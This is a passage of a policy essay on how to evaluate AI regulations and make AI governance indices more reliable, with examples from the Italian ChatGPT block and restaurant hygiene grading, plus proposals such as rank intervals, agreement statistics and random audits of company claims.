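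At least one AI order has been studied this way. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians began using tools to get around internet blocks. A later version of the study, with more programmers, found that the less experienced ones had briefly produced more and better code. The study is useful evidence of how the order affected programmers' work and of how people evaded the block, but it didn't measure whether anyone's privacy improved.

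A well-known study of restaurant grades shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. Los Angeles County began to make restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 per cent. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so admissions would have fallen anyway. They found the same apparent effect in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

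AI rules are also hard to evaluate because a company may respond to one country's rule by changing its product everywhere. The comparison countries then improve too, so the estimate understates the rule's effect. Rules about how organisations use AI, such as New York's hiring law, are easier to study because their effects are more local.

The EU's postponed rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems eight months before those embedded in products, so comparing the two groups could help test the rules' effects. But credit scoring software and medical devices differ in many other ways, and companies will prepare before the deadlines. A regulator could get clearer results by inspecting firms in random order and comparing those already inspected with those still waiting. Ho and colleagues similarly recommend pilots and randomised trials for evaluating AI systems.

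### Repairs to indices

Index makers can improve their indices without waiting for such trials. The simplest fix is to replace the single overall score with a dashboard that shows several results side by side, as the World Bank does with B-READY.

Index makers that want an overall ranking should print a rank interval beside every rank. GIRAI's makers have already calculated these intervals, so China could appear in the main table as "42nd (40–72)". Journalists would be less likely to report a five-place move as news if they could see that the country's interval spanned 30 places.

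Indices that rely on experts should also publish how far the experts agree. V-Dem does this through its ranges of uncertainty. A simpler option is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Suppose the squared difference between two reviewers' grades for the same company averages 0.5, and the squared difference between two grades drawn at random from the whole index averages 2. Alpha is then 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.8 and treat anything below about 0.67 as unreliable. The Future of Life Institute could publish alpha for each domain.

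Separate scores for the existence and operation of oversight, like those in B-READY, would help most in judging whether oversight is working. GIRAI already has some of the data. Of the two invented countries that tied on 15 points under GIRAI's rules, one would then score 15 for documents and 0 for action, and the other would score 9 for documents and 6 for action. The action score should eventually be based on inspections and corrected faults instead of workshops. A score for effect should stay blank until there is a credible estimate.

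Finally, somebody should check a random sample of the claims that earn points. The New York comptroller did this when its staff repeated the city's review of 32 companies. If one claim in ten is false, a check of 30 has a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one false claim. A sample that small won't measure the rate of false claims precisely, because three out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 27 per cent. But companies would know that any of their claims might be checked.

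Index makers can do some of this themselves by asking companies for records, although companies can refuse. The House of Commons committee lists the lack of independent checks on safety claims as a gap in British oversight. The European Commission can already demand documents from developers, so it could check a sample of their claims and publish the share that are true.
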